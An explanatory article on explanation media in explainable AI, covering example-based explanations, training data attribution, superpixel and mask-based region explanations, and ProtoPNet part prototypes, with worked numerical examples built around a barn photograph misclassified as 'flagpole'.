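# Explanation media in explainable AI: training instances, regions, pixels, saliency maps and mimic models

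## What an explanation medium is

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. A bank might use one to sort loan applications by risk, and a hospital might use one to sort X-rays by disease. Engineers usually build a classifier from training data, which are examples already labeled correctly. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match those labels. A deep neural network, the usual classifier for images, has millions of these numbers, and people cannot tell from reading them why a picture got its label. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to make such systems understandable to people.

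An explanation has to consist of something a person can look at, such as a few training examples, a heatmap, or a small decision tree. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2021) calls these kinds of object explanation media. The target model is the classifier being explained.

Which media will work depends partly on the input. A tabular classifier reads rows of a table whose columns have names. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small networks on two such tables, one with six chemical measurements for each wine and one with six physical attributes for each mushroom. Each entry in these tables means something by itself. An image classifier reads pixels, and none of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 picture means "roof" or "sky" by itself. A feature is any piece of information that describes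 an input. In *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for non-technical users, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) point out that a feature is useful in an explanation only if people can interpret it. People can interpret a house's age or a group of pixels that covers a car, but not a lone pixel.

### A barn labelled "flagpole"

The running example is a photograph of a barn with a weathervane, taken from an experiment in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021). The experiment used a version of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The network labelled the photograph "flagpole". Participants had to guess which of two labels the network, called "the robot", would choose.

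Several kinds of explanation could help them. The researchers showed four training images, two of flagpoles and two of barns. They also showed a saliency map, a heatmap that scores each pixel's importance for the output. The building scores lower than the weathervane on this map, which suggests that something has gone wrong. They could instead have outlined the weathervane as a single region, without per-pixel scores. Or they could have built a mimic model, a simpler model trained to reproduce the network's outputs, such as a short decision tree that a person can follow.

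### The four components of Bayesian Teaching

Yang, Folke and Shafto treat explanation as a kind of teaching, in which a teacher picks what to show and a learner draws a conclusion from it. Their framework, Bayesian Teaching, splits any explanation method into four components:

- The target inference, Θ, is what the person should come to know about the target model. In the running case it is the fact that this photograph gets the label "flagpole".
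- The explanation, x, is the object on display, for instance one particular set of four training images.
- The learner model, P_L(Θ|x), is a computable stand-in for the person. It gives the probability that someone who has seen x will arrive at Θ.
- The teacher model, P_T(x|Θ), is the selection rule. It gives the probability of choosing x when the aim is to convey Θ.

One equation, a form of Bayes' rule, ties them together:

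P_T(x|Θ) = P_L(Θ|x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ|x′) P(x′)

P(x) is the prior, the weight that x has before anyone considers how well it teaches. Designers often use it to favour simple explanations, such as shallow decision trees, or ones that need fewer resources. The sum Σ runs over every candidate explanation x′ in a pool, Ω, that the designer fixes in advance. Dividing by this sum makes the selection probabilities add up to one. The designer can also restrict the pool, for example to small sets of images, so that viewers have less to look at, or to heatmaps confined to the lungs in a chest X-ray.

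An invented example shows how the learner model and the prior combine. Suppose the pool has three candidates, and the learner model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of leading to the target inference. With equal priors, the teacher picks them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Now suppose the first candidate is also the most complicated, so its prior is 0.2, while the others have priors of 0.4 each. Multiplying each prior by the learner model's probability gives 0.18, 0.24 and 0.12, so the teacher is now most likely to pick the second candidate, with probability 4/9.

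In the barn experiment, the learner model was a network with the same architecture and parameters as the target model. The target model used roughly 100,000 training images, while the learner model used only the four on the screen. The learner model computed how well the barn photograph fitted with the two flagpole images and with the two barn images, then divided the flagpole fit by the sum of both. If the fits were 3 and 1, it would give "flagpole" a probability of 0.75. All candidate sets of four images had the same prior probability. There were about 10^11 possible sets, so the researchers sampled 1,000 random pairs of images from each category, which gave a million combinations to search.

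Most existing methods choose the single x with the highest probability. Yang, Folke and Shafto warn that if the learner model is somewhat wrong about real people, this x may be a bad explanation every time, whereas drawing explanations at random in proportion to P_T can do better on average. They also argue that every method has a learner model, whether or not its designers wrote one down. The model is often implicit in a loss function, the formula that the method minimises, which encodes an assumption about what a given x will convey.

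### Why the medium is only one choice

Researchers usually sort explanation methods by x alone, into example methods, feature methods and mimic methods. This doesn't show which target inference a method was built for. Training images, for example, have served at least three target inferences. Some methods choose images that convey the average member of each class as the model represents it internally, others choose images that represent the full range of a class, and the barn experiment chose images to convey one label.

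Different media can also serve the same aim. Suppose a doctor wants to know why an image classifier diagnosed cancer in one patient. An explanation could show which parts of the scan would flip the diagnosis if hidden, or it could show scans of other patients from both sides of the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different labels. Yang, Folke and Shafto argue that any medium can be combined with a target inference about how the model behaves on inputs. A target inference about the model's internal variables is more restrictive, because the learner model must then have the same mathematical form as the target model.

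### Cutting the same material finer

Three of the media in the barn case, whole images, regions and pixels, are the same material at different levels of granularity. Yang, Vong and colleagues treat pixels as very small examples and produce their saliency maps from the same equation, replacing x with a mask that hides parts of the picture. In everyday use the picture is usually new to the network, so its regions and pixels are the same kind of material as the training data but not part of it. Smaller pieces mean less on their own. A whole photograph of a flagpole is recognisable and a region often is, but a pixel gets its meaning from the pixels around it.

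A mimic model, such as a decision tree, is a second model fitted to the target model's outputs, whereas regions and pixels are parts of an image. This distinction is not perfectly sharp. Some methods compute feature scores by fitting a simple linear model around one input and then display its weights as a heatmap, so the viewer sees pixels even though the scores come from a mimic model.

EUCA, by Jin and colleagues, is another catalogue, based on what lay users can understand. The researchers surveyed the technical literature and found twelve forms of explanation that require no knowledge of machine learning. Three describe features (importance scores, the effect of one feature on the output, and the joint effect of several). Three are examples (similar cases, typical cases, and counterfactual cases, which resemble the input but get a different label). Two more are decision rules and decision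 trees, and the other four are background information (input, output, dataset and performance). The researchers then drew each form on cards and asked 32 laypeople to choose, rank and combine them for four tasks, including pricing a house and checking their diabetes risk. They identified each form's strengths and weaknesses from the participants' reactions. Similar examples were easy to understand but did not show which features to compare, and decision trees showed the decision process but could contain too much information. EUCA therefore describes what people say they want from each form, but it has no learner model, so it does not predict what they will conclude from it.

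### One decision or the whole model

The catalogue also marks each form as local or global. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the label on the barn photograph, while a global explanation concerns the model's general behaviour, such as its whole decision boundary. A similar example is local by definition, since it is similar to a particular input. Jin and colleagues count rules and trees as global. Importance scores can be either.

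Local explanations of well-chosen cases can together form a global explanation of a model. Yang, Folke and Shafto imagine a chief radiologist who must decide which scans an AI system can handle alone. The radiologist needs to know where the system goes wrong in general, so the explanation might be a curriculum, a selected series of cases with the decision boundary explained around each. A longer curriculum covers more of the model but takes more effort to study.

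### Two kinds of fidelity

"Fidelity" has two meanings in this literature. Model fidelity is how closely the explanation agrees with the target model. User fidelity is how often a person correctly predicts the target model's output. Bin Rawshan and colleagues use separate symbols for the target model's label, the label from the simpler mimic model that explains it, and the label the user expects the target model to give. If there are two possible labels and the mimic model matches the target model on 80% of inputs, a user who reads the mimic model correctly 90% of the time will match the target model on about 74% of inputs, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. The user and the mimic model are both right on 72% of inputs, and their errors cancel out on another 2%.

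High model fidelity does not guarantee high user fidelity. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with a heatmap over the stretch that supposedly determined the class. They shifted the heatmap to vary its overlap with the true stretch. Participants correctly predicted the AI's label 69% of the time at 100% overlap, 62.5% at 85%, 54% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The results were too uncertain to establish a difference between 100% and 85% overlap. Even with perfectly placed heatmaps, many participants stayed near chance.

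Accuracy compares a label with the truth, so it differs from both kinds of fidelity. In the running case, a participant who answers "barn" identifies the photograph correctly but gets the network's label wrong.

### Forward simulation and belief projection

Both experiments use forward simulation, one of the human tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. A person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output rather than the true label. In the related task of counterfactual simulation, the person says what would have to change for the output to change.

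Forward simulation tests are easy to design badly. Many explanations reveal the model's output, which makes predicting it trivial. And if the model is usually right, people can score well by naming the true label and ignoring the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore balanced their test items between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. The barn experiment used 100 pictures the model got wrong and only 50 it got right, so always naming the true label would score just 33%. Some researchers now replace human participants with language models, because human studies are hard to scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can predict the output without using the explanation, in which case a correct prediction is no evidence that the explanation helped.

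People who predict the true label may be assuming that the classifier will judge an input as they would, which is called belief projection. In a follow-up study in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) asked people to predict a network's labels for 89 pictures without explanations. Participants expected the correct label in 73% of trials, although the network labelled only 30 of the 89 pictures correctly. This result fits belief projection, but it also fits a general belief that computers are good at recognising pictures. Both would lead to the same predictions on easy pictures, where a person's own answer is the correct one.

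In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), people made economic choices about matters such as risk and delayed payment, then predicted what GPT-4o, a language model, would choose on a user's behalf. Their predictions correlated strongly with their own choices, and people with more experience of such systems showed no clear sign of projecting their preferences onto the model less. These choices have no correct answer, so the result makes it harder to attribute the pattern to faith in accurate machines, although generative AI differs from an image classifier.

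Belief projection matters for the learner model, which has to start from what people believe before they see any explanation. The neural network in the barn experiment lacked this starting point, and Yang, Folke and Shafto later criticised it for that and for predicting human answers only weakly. Their replacement model starts with the guesses people make unaided. It then compares the displayed saliency map with the one people would draw to justify each label, and shifts its prediction towards the label whose drawn map is more similar.

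Projection also limits where an explanation can improve user fidelity. If a person already expects the output the network gives, an explanation can't make their prediction more accurate. The barn photograph leaves room for improvement because someone who sees a barn will wrongly expect the network to label it "barn".

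## Whole training instances as explanations

One way to explain why a network labels a photograph of a barn "flagpole" is to show photographs from its training data. These methods score the training images by some rule and output the few that score highest. The rules measure different things, so two methods can pick different images for the same prediction.

In a simple case, five training examples lie on a line, with class A at 1, 2 and 4 and class B at 6 and 9. The target model splits the line at 5, so it labels a new input at 5.5 as B. To explain this label, a designer can show one example from each class.

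### Nearest neighbours in a network's feature space

The simplest rule is to show the training examples closest to the new input. On the line, these are 4 from class A and 6 from class B.

For photographs, the distance between pixel values is a poor guide. As Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, point out, shifting a picture slightly can change this distance a lot, although people barely notice the shift. Designers therefore usually compare images by the network's own features. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the network computes its label from the list in the last hidden layer. In ResNet-50 this list has 2,048 numbers. A program runs every training image x through the network once and stores its list, h(x). For a new image x′, it computes h(x′) and returns the training images at the smallest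 distance, or those with the highest cosine similarity:

cos(h(x), h(x′)) = h(x)·h(x′) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(x′)‖)

The dot product h(x)·h(x′) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖h(x)‖ is the length of h(x) as a vector. The cosine is 1 when both vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, applied three minimal tests to such scores. For the randomization test, they ranked the training examples with the trained network, then with an untrained one with random parameters. If the two rankings agree, the score does not reflect what the network has learned. The identical class test requires the top-ranked example to have the label that the network gave the new input. An explanation that fails this test is like "this is a cat because it resembles this dog". For the identical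 subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained a network on those, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the input.

Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer passed the randomization test. It found an example of the right class 89% of the time on average, against 67% for cosine similarity between raw inputs. This advantage nearly disappeared on the subclass test (64% against 62%), probably because a network trained to separate two merged classes can do so without keeping the original classes apart in its last layer. Combining all hidden layers raised the subclass result to 74%, but the combined measure failed the randomization test.

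### Prototypes and criticisms

Nearest neighbours explain one prediction. To see what a whole class looks like, people need typical examples, called prototypes. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that people also need criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes fail to represent. Their method, MMD-critic, takes a set of n examples, the number m of prototypes to show, and a kernel k(x, y), which scores how similar two examples are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which equals 1 for identical examples and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by γ.

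MMD-critic looks for the subset S of m examples whose distribution is closest to that of the full set. It measures the gap with the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) − (2/nm) Σ_i Σ_{s∈S} k(x_i, x_s) + (1/m²) Σ_{s,t∈S} k(x_s, x_t)

The sum over all pairs in the data does not depend on S. The sum with the minus sign rewards prototypes that resemble many examples, and the sum over pairs of prototypes penalises prototypes that resemble each other. When choosing one prototype for class A on the line, the method picks 2, which is closest overall to the others. In class B, 6 and 9 tie.

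Checking every subset would take too long, so the method searches greedily. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the example that lowers MMD² the most (*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, 2022). Jitkrittum (2017), in slides that share the title of Kim and colleagues' paper, gives conditions under which this search achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction. One condition is that the similarity between any two different examples is at most roughly 1/n³ of an example's similarity to itself, where n is the number of examples. For 1,000 images, that limit is roughly a billionth, so the guarantee doesn't cover kernels that measure ordinary resemblance between images.

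To find criticisms, MMD-critic computes a witness function, which compares how densely the data and the prototypes cover a point x:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ_i k(x, x_i) − (1/m) Σ_{s∈S} k(x, x_s)

A large positive value of f means the prototypes underrepresent this part of the data, and a large negative value means they overrepresent it. The method picks criticisms where f is far from zero and favors sets of criticisms that differ from one another. For class A with its prototype at 2 and a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1/2, f is about −0.07 at 1 and 0.25 at 4, so the criticism is 4. When Kim and colleagues ran the method on ImageNet photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

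Whether MMD-critic's output explains a classifier depends on what its kernel compares. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) classes MMD-critic as a "before the model" method because it analyses only the distribution of a dataset. With a kernel on raw pixels, two very different classifiers trained on the same data would get the same prototypes. But a kernel can also compare the classifier's own features, an option offered by Xplique's implementation, *MMDCritic*. The prototypes then show which examples are typical of a class as the network represents it. Yang, Folke and Shafto interpret the method this way, with the distribution of those representations as the target inference.

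Other designers build prototypes into the network and adjust them during training. This is now common in medical imaging, but few researchers check the resulting explanations. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 core papers. Only 26 offered explicit explanations from cases or parts of images, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

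### Sets chosen to teach a conclusion

Bayesian Teaching scores whole sets of examples instead of single ones, by how likely each set is to lead the learner model to the target inference. Suppose the learner on the line sees one example from each class and puts the boundary midway between them. There are six possible pairs:

| Examples shown | Learner's boundary | Learner's label for 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
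| 1 and 6 | 3.5 | B |
| 1 and 9 | 5 | B |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | B |
| 2 and 9 | 5.5 | undecided |
| 4 and 6 | 5 | B |
| 4 and 9 | 6.5 | A |

If the target inference is the label at 5.5, four pairs lead the learner to the correct label: (1, 6), (1, 9), (2, 6) and (4, 6). The pair (4, 9) leads it to the wrong label, although the target model labels both examples in that pair correctly. If the learner guesses at random when undecided and all pairs have equal priors, the teacher picks each of the four good pairs with probability 2/9, picks (2, 9) with probability 1/9, and never picks (4, 9).

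If the target inference is the boundary, only the pairs (1, 9) and (4, 6) work, and the teacher picks each half the time. The best examples therefore depend on the target inference. A person who has seen 1 and 6 predicts the label at 5.5 correctly but is wrong about every input between 3.5 and 5. Prototypes also miss the boundary, since (2, 6) puts it at 4 and (2, 9) at 5.5. The nearest neighbours, 4 and 6, give the exact boundary only because it happens to lie halfway between them.

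For the barn photograph, Yang, Vong and colleagues needed a learner model that could draw conclusions from four images. They replaced the final classification layer of ResNet-50 with probabilistic linear discriminant analysis, or PLDA, which describes each category as a bell-shaped cloud of points in feature space. They used the resulting ResNet-50-PLDA as both the target model and the learner model. To score a candidate set, they followed these steps:

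1. They passed the barn photograph and the four examples through ResNet-50, then shifted, rotated and scaled each list of features to get a vector u.
2. For each category, they estimated a centre from its two examples, u₁ and u₂. Along any one dimension the centre is (u₁ + u₂) × Ψ/(2Ψ + 1), where Ψ measures how far apart categories typically are, relative to the spread within a category. The variance around this centre is Ψ/(2Ψ + 1) + 1.
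3. They computed how probable the barn photograph was under each of the two bell curves. These two probabilities are the fits that the learner model compares.

In one dimension, with Ψ = 2 and flagpole examples at 3 and 4, the centre is 7 × 2/5 = 2.8, which is below the midpoint of 3.5. The formula pulls the centre towards zero, the average of all categories, because two examples are weak evidence about a whole category.

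Training the learner on a candidate set therefore takes little computation, because the ResNet-50 weights and Ψ stay fixed and only the centres of the two categories change from set to set. The researchers justified the fixed part by noting that ResNet-50 was trained on human labels and predicts such labels well.

They called a set helpful if it scored above 0.8. For comparison, they also assembled trials whose scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The scores of their million candidate sets usually covered this whole range. For the same photograph and two categories, some sets would lead the learner model firmly to "flagpole" and others just as firmly to "barn".

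This approach requires a large search. In an early statement of it, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2017), Yang and Shafto note that the number of candidate sets grows combinatorially with set size. A pool of 1,000 images contains about 41 billion different sets of four. For larger sets, designers have to sample promising candidates instead of scoring them all.

### Examples that caused the prediction

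A set of training examples can teach a prediction perfectly without having caused it. Suppose the target model set its boundary at 5, the midpoint between the two innermost examples, 4 and 6. Deleting 1, 2 or 9 would change nothing. Deleting 4 would move the boundary to 4, but the label at 5.5 would stay the same. Only deleting 6 would flip that label, by moving the boundary to 6.5. The pair (1, 9) still teaches the true boundary, although neither example affected it.

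Training data attribution scores each training example by its effect on a given prediction. The most direct way is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes retraining as the gold standard but computationally impractical for large networks. Most methods therefore estimate the result of retraining.

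Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics for this purpose. Write L(z) for the loss on an example z, which is low when the model gives z its label with high probability. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast this loss changes as each of the model's parameters increases. If training gave z slightly more weight, the loss on a test input z′ would change at the rate

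I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how quickly that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values in each direction. Deleting z amounts to reducing its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −I(z, z′)/n. If I is negative, more weight on z would lower the test loss, so z helps.

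The formula assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, meets these conditions. For such a model trained on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang computed the influence of the 500 most influential examples on one misclassified digit, and the predictions closely matched the results of actual retraining. Deep networks violate the assumptions, but Koh and Liang found that the estimates remained informative for a small one. The Hessian has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters, so they used a method that never writes it out.

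They also compared influence with resemblance. In a model that separated 1s from 7s, some training images of a 7 made the model less confident that a test image was a 7, even though every 7 would have counted as helpful under a pixel-based similarity score.

### The gradient-cosine score

A cheaper score drops the Hessian. Charpiat and colleagues proposed it as a measure of how similar two inputs are to a network, and Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, derive a version for losses. Write g for the gradient of the loss on a training example and g′ for the gradient of the loss on the test input, both at the trained parameters θ. A small change δ in the parameters changes the training example's loss to approximately

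L(z; θ + δ) ≈ L(z; θ) + g·δ

To reduce this loss by a small amount ε, choose δ = −ε g/‖g‖², which makes g·δ equal to −ε. The same step changes the loss on the test input by

g′·δ = −ε (g′·g)/‖g‖²

If g′·g is positive, learning from the training example also lowers the test loss, so the example is helpful. If it is negative, the test loss rises and the example is harmful. This quantity depends on which of the two inputs comes first, because it divides by the length of only one gradient. Dividing by both lengths gives a symmetric score between −1 and 1:

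S(z, z′) = g·g′ / (‖g‖ ‖g′‖)

Suppose a model has two parameters and g′ = (4, 3). A training example with g = (3, 4) scores 24/25 = 0.96, and a step that lowers its loss by 0.1 lowers the test loss by 0.096. An example with g = (−4, 3) scores −7/25 = −0.28, and a step of the same size raises the test loss by 0.028.

The meaning of a score's sign depends on the label used to compute the test loss. Explaining the network's output for the barn photograph requires the network's own label, "flagpole". Positive scores then mark training images that push the network towards that answer, while negative scores tend to mark images that the network treats as similar but that have another label, such as barns. Finding the source of the error requires the true label, "barn", and the images that contributed to the error then have negative scores.

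Charpiat and colleagues showed how this score relates to nearest neighbours. In a simple network, the gradient of the output lists the activity of every unit, weighted by how much that activity can affect the output. Comparing gradients is therefore like comparing features from all layers at once, using weights from the network instead of choosing a layer arbitrarily. They used gradients of the output rather than the loss because loss gradients also depend on the training labels. With noisy labels, loss gradients point in random directions once training has converged.

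In Hanawa and colleagues' tests, the gradient cosine did best, finding an example of the right class 99.6% of the time and of the right subclass 75% of the time. The plain dot product of the gradients scored 70% and 40%, and influence functions scored 37% and 31%. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) gives the chance level for the class test as one divided by the number of classes, so 10% for ten classes. One probable reason for the gap is that examples with a high training loss have large gradients. Koh and Liang note that such outliers can dominate influence scores. The cosine removes this advantage because it does not depend on the gradients' length.

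However, these tests reward explanations that look sensible. Koh and Liang's harmful 7s show that real effects do not always follow class labels, so a poor result on the class test does not prove that influence functions identify the wrong causes. The gradient cosine estimates how one more training step on an example would change the finished network, which may differ from the example's effect during the original training.

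### What each kind of example allows a reader to conclude

In Hanawa and colleagues' example of a similarity-based explanation, the model labels an image "cat" because similar images in its training data were also cats. The word "because" is too strong here. A reader can conclude from a nearest neighbour that the network represents the two images alike and that the training image has a certain label, but not that the prediction would differ without that image.

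Attribution supports the claim that the network would have been less sure of its label if this example had carried less weight. The example doesn't have to look like the input, and a low score doesn't prove that an example is irrelevant. If the line had two class B examples at 6, deleting either one wouldn't move the boundary, because the other would still be there. Both would have leave-one-out scores of zero, even though together they decide the label at 5.5.

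*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores sets of training examples. A set's score is how much removing it increases the model's uncertainty about a prediction. Examples that settle a doubtful case raise the score, and varied sets tend to score higher than sets of near-duplicates.

The sets of examples that Bayesian Teaching selects show that a person who reasons like the learner model will arrive at the right answer. They support neither kind of claim, so it is a mistake to read the four images beside the barn as the ones that made the network answer "flagpole".

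### How reliable attribution scores are

Researchers usually check attribution scores with the linear datamodeling score, which *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes. They draw many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model on each, and record its output for one input. They also predict each output from the attribution scores, typically by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the actual and predicted outputs, so a score of 1 means that both rank the subsets in the same order.

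Estimates of how adding or removing training data changes a model's outputs have improved quickly. *MAGIC* (2025) combines classical influence methods with metadifferentiation, which computes derivatives through the training process, and reports nearly optimal estimates.

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, went further and wrote a network's output as an exact sum. The sum starts from the untrained network's output and adds a contribution from every training example at every step, plus a term for weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training. Computed numerically, it reproduced every classification decision of two small image networks. But a full record needs a number for each combination of step, parameter, training example and output, which comes to 20 trillion for a run with 1,000 steps, a million parameters, 10,000 examples and two outputs. The sum also describes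 only the run that took place. Deleting an example would alter every later step, so the example's contribution does not predict how retraining without it would change the output.

Other results give reasons for caution:

- **Chance in training.** Networks start from random parameters and process their data in random order, so the same training set can produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution should predict how the whole distribution of outputs across training runs depends on the data. Some examples change this distribution drastically without changing its average. They also show that influence functions arise naturally in this setting without the assumption of a single minimum, which may help explain why they are useful for deep networks.
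- **Mismatch with the actual training procedure.** Some methods follow an example's effect through the steps of training. According to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), their formulas introduce errors when they assume a different optimizer, batch composition or learning-rate schedule from the one used. Matching the formula to the optimizer and tracking effects over shorter stretches of training led to better choices of training data, both for an image classifier and for a small language model.
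- **Signal without learning.** *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes scores computed on networks with random parameters. Their datamodeling scores were still clearly above zero, especially for a method called TRAK. Some of what attribution picks up must therefore come from the data and the network's architecture, so a score above zero is weak evidence that the method has traced what the network learned.
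- **Manipulation.** *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely considered participants who manipulate attribution scores while their data remain useful. This matters most where people receive payment or credit according to the scores.

The claim that a training image caused the label of a single photograph is safest when it describes a tendency across training runs and is backed by retraining on a sample of cases. Without such checks, a ranked list of influential images is a set of leads for further investigation.

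### Which example mattered, but not what in it

Even a perfect attribution score applies to a whole training image, so it can't show which of the image's features influenced the network. If a training image of a flagpole pushed the network towards its answer for the barn, the cause might be the pole, the sky behind it or the angle of the shot. Bacha and George make the same point about attribution in general, and their method, training feature attribution, marks the influential regions within training images.

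When the relevant part of each example isn't marked, viewers have to find it by comparing examples. If two flagpole photographs share only a thin vertical object, that object is probably the relevant part, but if they also share a blue sky, it could be either. Participants in Jin and colleagues' card study had this difficulty with similar examples.

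## Image regions as explanations

A region is a connected part of an image that an explanation treats as one unit, such as a weathervane, a roof or a bird's head. Four photographs of flagpoles may not show whether the pole or the sky influenced the network, so a designer can outline the region that did. People can often name a region and find it again in other photographs, which they can't do with a single pixel.

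A person or an algorithm has to decide where each region ends, and this choice limits what the explanation can show. If the weathervane and the barn's roof are in one region, they share a score, and a viewer can't tell which of them produced the label "flagpole". Regions can also be too small. If the pole is split into five pieces, hiding any one of them may barely change the output, because the other four still look like a pole, and so all five seem unimportant.

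Some networks divide the image into regions themselves. A vision transformer first splits its input into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels. When Bacha and George computed importance maps for such a network, the squares were visible in the maps and finer detail was lost.

### Switching superpixels on and off

A superpixel is a group of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture. A segmentation algorithm divides the picture into superpixels, usually without consulting the classifier. A program then hides some of them, for example by painting them grey, and records the classifier's score for the label in question. Here are some invented results for the barn photograph, cut into three superpixels:

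| Visible superpixels | Score for "flagpole" |
|---|---|
| weathervane, building, sky | 0.60 |
| building, sky | 0.10 |
| weathervane, sky | 0.80 |
| weathervane, building | 0.30 |
| building | 0.08 |

Hiding the weathervane lowers the score by 0.50, and hiding the sky lowers it by 0.30. Hiding the building raises it by 0.20, so the building counts against "flagpole". But a single score per superpixel can't show that the effect of the sky depends on what else is visible. The sky adds 0.30 when the weathervane is visible and only 0.02 when it is hidden, perhaps because a thin object looks like a flagpole only against the sky.

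Three superpixels give eight combinations, but 30 give more than a billion, so programs test only a sample. LIME, a widely used method, fits a linear model to the sampled results and uses its weights as the superpixels' scores.

Painting over parts of a picture also creates images unlike any in the training data, so the score may change because of the grey shape itself. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for evaluations that delete pixels, and it applies to superpixels too.

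### Searching for a region that is enough

A program can search for the region that best preserves the classifier's score, instead of cutting the picture into regions in advance. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) does this with a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. Pixels at 1 stay sharp, and pixels at 0 become heavily blurred. Applying the mask to a picture x gives m ⊗ x, and the classifier's score on the result is Φ(m ⊗ x).

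An earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi maximised this score minus two penalties, one for a large mask and one for an irregular shape. The result depended on how heavily the designer weighted each penalty, and there was no principled way to compare the masks that different weights produced. The newer method fixes the area instead:

m_a = argmax Φ(m ⊗ x), over all smooth masks m that cover a fraction a of the picture

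The program repeats this search for several areas and keeps the smallest one that reaches a threshold Φ₀:

a* = min{a : Φ(m_a ⊗ x) ≥ Φ₀}

The resulting mask is called an extremal perturbation. In most of the experiments, the areas were 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image, and the threshold was the original image's score. A result of 20% therefore means that the best 20% region scored at least as high as the whole image, while the best 10% region did not. That region is sufficient for the score, at least when the rest is blurred, though other regions may be sufficient too.

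To enforce the target area, the program sorts the mask's values and penalises their squared distance from a list of zeros followed by ones. For five pixels and an area of 40%, the target is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with the sorted values (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1) gets a penalty of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The method allows only masks whose values change gradually from pixel to pixel, because an unrestricted search tends to find odd patterns that exploit quirks of the network.

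On ImageNet photographs, the smallest masks picked out distinctive parts, such as an elephant's tusk or a banjo's fretboard, and larger ones included more of the object. For 98.45% of the validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards a*. The masks also passed a randomisation test, because randomising the network's parameters changed them.

Fong and colleagues also converted the masks into heatmaps and checked whether the highest point fell on the labelled object. On one standard collection it did 88% of the time, compared with 70% for always pointing at the centre. But this test measures agreement with human labels, so a perfectly faithful mask for "flagpole" on the barn photograph would fail it because the picture contains no flagpole.

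A reverse search finds the region whose removal lowers the score the most. The two searches can select different regions. In a photograph of two dogs, one dog may be enough to preserve the label "dog", but removing the label requires hiding both.

### Matching parts to parts of training images

A mask shows where the evidence is but not what the network takes it for. Part prototypes add this by pairing a patch of the input with a patch of a training image. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built the first well-known network of this kind, ProtoPNet, and trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. It classifies a picture in four steps:

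1. Convolutional layers turn the 224-by-224 picture into a 7-by-7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of features.
2. The network compares every cell with every prototype, which is a list of the same length. There are ten prototypes per species.
3. For each prototype, the network keeps the similarity of the closest cell. If d² is the squared distance between the two lists, the similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
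4. A final layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is about 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01 and 0.7 at a squared distance of 1. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.4 against a prototype of its wing.

Training first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, so that each picture has a cell close to some prototype of its own species and far from those of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species, so that people can see it as a real image patch. Finally, it tunes the weights of the last layer. ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of ordinary networks with the same convolutional layers.

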